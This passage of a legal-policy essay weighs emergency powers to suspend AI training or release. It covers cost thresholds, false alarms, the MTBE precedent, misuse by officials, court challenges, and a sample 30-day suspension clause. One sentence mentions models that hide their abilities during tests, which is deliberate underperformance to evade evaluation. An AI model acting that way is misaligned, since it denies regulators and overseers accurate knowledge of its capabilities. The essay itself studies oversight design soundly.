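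The comparison is hardest when the probabilities are unknown. Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood cost-benefit analysis may be unable to quantify. One alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A Lawfare article argues that AI is a prime candidate for this rule.

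The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would use maximin only if the threat is realistic, there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. Sunstein answers that people usually give up a great deal. For AI, how much they give up depends on how long the halt lasts. Users can do without one model for a month, but stopping frontier development for years might delay important medical research. Gardiner's argument therefore supports a short pause much better than a long halt.

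### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that a halt costs *C*, that it would prevent harm *H* if the danger is real, and that *p* is the probability that it is. A false alarm wastes *C*. A missed danger loses *H* − *C*, the harm the halt would have prevented minus what the halt would have cost. Halting is the better choice when

*p* × (*H* − *C*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / *H*

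This is the rule from *Ethyl* with the cost of the halt as the threshold. Suppose a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm. A 30-day pause costing $500 million would be worthwhile if the probability of danger were above 1 percent. For a year-long halt costing $10 billion, the probability would have to be above 20 percent. Both percentages assume that the halt would prevent the harm. If the pause had only an even chance of doing so, the required probability would double to 2 percent.

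Officials can use the rule if they have reason to think the probability is above or below the threshold, even if they don't know it exactly. Sunstein recommends a similar break-even test when analysts can estimate the range of costs and benefits but not the probabilities within it. For example, if a technology costs $500 million and its benefits lie between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities.

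Even a good test would produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. A flagged model would then have about a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, which is enough for the pause but not for the year-long halt.

A pause also lets officials learn something before they make the larger decision. Suppose 30 days of further testing would show for certain whether the flagged model is dangerous.

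| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | 15% × $50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Halt it for a year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Pause and test, then halt only if it is dangerous | $0.5 billion + 15% × $10 billion | $2 billion |

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. Such a pause makes most sense before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a treatment, so the argument for a pause weakens as it gets longer.

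*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that some harm is inevitable as society learns about AI, because nobody can foresee every outcome. If people can discover a problem only by using a model, a pause stops them from learning about it. This objection is strong for harms that emerge in ordinary use but weaker for abilities a laboratory can test, such as helping with a weapon.

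Drafters could require each pause order to name the question officials expect to answer and the tests they will run. This would discourage pauses that only postpone a decision. But it would also make it harder to pause a model that hides its abilities during tests, which may be one of the most dangerous kinds.

### When the remedy creates a new danger

As refiners took lead out of gasoline, some replaced it with methyl tertiary-butyl ether, or MTBE, which also prevents engine knock. MTBE dissolves easily in water, moves quickly through the ground and breaks down slowly. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground storage tanks. An EPA-appointed expert panel reported in 1999 that 5 to 10 percent of community drinking-water supplies in areas that used MTBE heavily contained detectable amounts. Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about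 half its water. MTBE causes cancer in rats and mice, although researchers had no comparable studies of people.

The history gives only qualified support to the argument against removing lead. Thomas McGarity notes in *MTBE* that less than 5 percent of the MTBE produced by the early 2000s was for preventing knock. Most of it went into the cleaner-burning gasoline that Congress required in 1990 for the smoggiest cities, where it helped cut benzene and carbon monoxide. The oil industry also considered the contamination modest, noting that tests had found MTBE in only 1.9 percent of California's public water systems.

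McGarity identifies five decisions between 1979 and 1990 that could have prevented the crisis or made it much less severe. For example, EPA allowed MTBE into gasoline in 1979 and required only limited toxicity testing in 1988. He concludes that regulators needed to be more precautionary and to consider water as well as air. The case supports Sunstein's warning about side effects but not less regulation, because testing the replacement properly would itself have been precautionary.

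The Clean Air Act required EPA to compare a fuel additive with its likely replacement, but only before a ban, and only for harm from emissions. The requirement therefore didn't apply when EPA limited lead in 1973 without banning it, and it wouldn't have covered harm from leaking tanks, since leaks are not car emissions. An AI statute could require a broader comparison, covering what developers and users would do during a halt and any kind of harm that might result.

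A halt could move users to another model, researchers to another company, or training to another country. If a foreign rival is six months behind the leading American developer, halting the American company for a year might delay a dangerous ability by only six months. After that, the most capable model would belong to a company beyond the reach of US law. The delay could be longer if the rival depends on copying the leader's methods. The June order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, too short to show where work would go during a long halt.

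Congress could reduce the shift of work to other models within the United States by applying an order to every model with the same dangerous ability, but that would also multiply the harm from a false alarm. Only agreements with other governments would do much to keep work from moving abroad. Requiring a study of these effects makes sense before a long halt, but it would delay a short pause and give companies another finding to challenge.

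### Misuse by officials

A loose standard would make it easier for an official to punish a critic or help a favored company. Commercial interests already use precaution this way. Sunstein's 2003 article gives the example of European farmers invoking it against American competitors, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. An AI developer could similarly lobby for a halt on a rival's model. An official might also threaten an order privately to win a concession, leaving no finding for a court to review.

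The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) illustrates the wider problem with emergency powers. The case concerned President Trump's use of a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to impose tariffs. Within days, he raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent. Chief Justice Roberts quoted a 1952 opinion's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that dozens of emergencies under the law were still in force, including the first, declared over four decades earlier during the Iranian hostage crisis.

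Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has one useful safeguard against repeated orders. If a provisional order lapses, Commerce cannot issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Other safeguards are weaker. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice, and Section 8 does not require Commerce to publish any methods for assessing risk.

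Congress could require the Secretary to publish the methods behind an order, explain why it covers one model and not others with similar abilities, and disclose any contact with the developer's competitors about it. Disclosing contacts would take little time, but comparing models would take longer, so the Secretary might have to do it after a short pause had begun. Publishing evidence could teach people how to misuse a model, so a judge would need to see the most sensitive parts in private.

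An expiry date protects against misuse even if Congress is divided. Under the 1977 law, Congress needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the President can veto it. If an AI order lapses automatically, Congress does not need a two-thirds majority to stop an abuse. But the order might also lapse during a real emergency.

### Officials who decline to look

Officials can also leave a power unused. EPA took ten years to move from a petition on greenhouse gases to its first standards, and the government dropped the Denka case without finding that the danger had passed.

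A deadline for answering petitions would force the Secretary to decide. The Secretary could still deny a petition, but would have to give reasons that the public and Congress could examine.

Opponents of AI might file thousands of petitions, and an official with thin evidence and a deadline to meet would probably deny them. Congress could let the department answer similar petitions together and reject repeated ones that contain no new evidence. The rules on standing would still keep most petitioners from enforcing the deadline in court.

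A company's report could trigger a deadline for the Secretary's decision without a petition. A draft bill by Dean Ball, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would require large developers to publish criteria for stopping training or release. Critical safety incidents would include the first time a model crossed its developer's own threshold for a dangerous ability. Ball opposes prescriptive regulation of a technology that is "still nascent," and he relies mainly on transparency and lawsuits. But Congress could combine his reporting idea with an endangerment standard by requiring the Secretary to decide whether the standard is met within a fixed time after such a report. This would give companies a reason to set their thresholds too high.

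### Surviving in court

A company that received an order could challenge the statute itself, for example on non-delegation grounds. Congress may not give away its legislative power, so a law that delegates authority must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since the 1930s. In 2001 it upheld the Clean Air Act's instruction to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health", though it added that broader powers need more guidance. In 2025 it rejected another non-delegation challenge by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

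An AI endangerment standard would probably survive if it named a specific harm, such as mass casualties. A power to halt anything that endangers "public welfare" would be more vulnerable, because it could cover lost jobs or offensive speech. But if the standard named the harm, officials could not act on a serious danger that the drafters had left out.

The major questions doctrine is a greater threat. The 1977 law at issue in *Learning Resources* allows a President who has declared an emergency to "regulate" importation. President Trump relied on that word to tax imports from all trading partners at 10 percent or more. Six Justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs. Three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from it. Justice Kagan and the other two reached the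 same result through an ordinary reading of the text.

No majority therefore supported applying the doctrine to emergency laws. Roberts also stressed that taxation is a core power of Congress, so the ruling is a less direct guide to an order stopping a private company's work. Still, a drafter would be unwise to give the Secretary only a general power to "regulate" AI and hope that judges would read it to include a power to halt training.

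Roberts listed tariff statutes that did give clear authority, and their features would suit an AI law. One caps a temporary import charge at 15 percent and 150 days. Others require an investigation, public hearings or published findings first. An AI statute could similarly grant an explicit power to suspend training and limit how long a suspension lasts. However, more precise limits are more likely to exclude an emergency that Congress did not expect.

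Officials might have to stop a model before its developer has had a hearing, which raises a separate question of constitutional due process. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power over coal mines, rejecting mine operators' argument that they should have a hearing first. After a federal inspection, the Interior Secretary could order a mine to stop at once if it created an imminent danger to public health or safety, or significant and imminent environmental harm.

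The Court held that protecting public health and safety can justify acting before a hearing. It relied on the statute's fairly specific definition of danger and on the prompt review available afterwards. An operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. The operators pointed to orders that had proved mistaken, but the Court replied that errors can occur in any regulatory program and that the question was whether the procedure was fair.

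*Hodel* is good authority for a short AI pause followed by a prompt hearing, but it is less helpful for a pause based on a looser test. The mining law required a reasonable expectation that the danger would cause substantial physical harm before anyone could remove it, and inspectors had visited the site. A company might argue that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" is too vague by comparison. The government's best answer would be a short time limit and a quick hearing, even though preparing for the hearing would take experts away from investigating the model.

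### Surviving a change of administration

Drafters can make it harder for an administration to undo a statute by reinterpreting it, but no wording can stop a later Congress from repealing it.

The most important step is to name AI and the power to halt in the text. EPA rescinded its greenhouse-gas finding by arguing that the Clean Air Act did not cover global climate change, and a clear reference to climate in the endangerment test would have made that argument much weaker. But the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant had also let EPA address a problem Congress had not foreseen. A law that names a particular technology is harder to reinterpret but may not cover later ones.

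The FRONTIER Act's definition could become outdated because the Under Secretary may raise its threshold of 10^26 computing operations by regulation, but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to produce a model with the same dangerous ability, and that model could fall outside the law. A broader definition, or a power to lower the threshold, would avoid this problem but could bring smaller companies under the law.

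Congress should also state that the Secretary may not consider cost when deciding whether a danger exists. Otherwise a later administration could deny the danger because the remedy was expensive, as EPA now argues it may do for greenhouse gases. Costs still matter under the rule *p* > *C* / *H*, but Congress can account for them by setting a lower threshold for a cheap pause and a higher one for an expensive halt, so that the Secretary has to judge only the evidence of danger. Because using the power is optional, the Secretary can still decline to order a halt that would do more harm than good.

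A required report from a technical panel would give judges something to compare with an official's reasons. If the Secretary needed a report before extending a halt or withdrawing a finding, a new administration could not quietly ignore the evidence. Many qualified experts work for AI companies or depend on their funding, so the panel would need strict conflict-of-interest rules. An administration could still try to fill the panel with allies, but staggered terms would slow that down and published dissents would make it easier to notice.

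The deadline for answering petitions would also help here. Anyone who thought a later administration had stopped acting on a real danger could submit new evidence and demand an answer.

### A sample clause

These choices could be combined in a clause like this:

> (a) The Secretary may suspend the training, internal use or release of any artificial intelligence model for up to 30 days after finding in writing, without regard to cost, that the activity may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the lives of more than 50 people.
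>
> (b) A federal court may extend the suspension for up to 180 days at a time if the Secretary shows, with a public report from the technical panel, that the activity more likely than not presents a significant risk to the lives of more than 50 people and that no narrower order would suffice.
>
> (c) The Secretary shall grant or deny any petition for a suspension within 60 days and give reasons.

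In paragraph (a), "suspend the training, internal use or release" gives the clear authorization that the 1977 emergency law lacked for tariffs. It also covers work inside a company before the public sees a model. "Any artificial intelligence model" avoids a computing threshold that could become outdated. The 30-day limit reduces the harm from false alarms. "In writing" prevents a repeat of June's order, which rested on evidence officials presented orally.

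"May reasonably be anticipated to endanger" is the lower threshold, taken from the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments. The Secretary could act on suggestive evidence but not on a guess. "More than 50 people" matches the casualty threshold in the FRONTIER Act, but the deaths would not have to come from one incident. The clause would not cover a purely economic disaster. It would cover only dangers that officials could connect to a particular model, so slowing the whole industry would require ordinary rulemaking.

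Under paragraph (b), the decision passes from the Secretary to a judge, who has less reason to favor one company over another. The government must show that a "significant risk" is "more likely than not" to exist, a test taken from the benzene case, so a well-supported 10 percent chance of mass deaths could be enough. If half the experts put the chance at 10 percent and half put it at almost zero, the government might lose, and the emergency controls could end after 30 days even if the danger were real.

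The "public report" lets outsiders check the evidence, though the panel would need to remove details that could help an attacker. The requirement that "no narrower order would suffice" means the government must consider blocking one use of a model before stopping all of them. The 180-day limit forces the government to return with current evidence, which matters because AI changes quickly.

A judge might need more than 30 days to decide, so the full statute should briefly extend the suspension when the government files its case, as the Clean Air Act did for 14 days in the Limetree dispute. It should also give the developer a hearing within the first few days and bar a second suspension on the same facts.

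In paragraph (c), "grant or deny" rules out an indefinite delay, and "with reasons" gives Congress and the public an explanation to examine. The sixty-day deadline is half the time allowed by the job-training law that Justice Scalia cited in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. A petition about an immediate threat would need a faster answer, but a shorter deadline for all petitions would encourage officials to deny them without studying the evidence.
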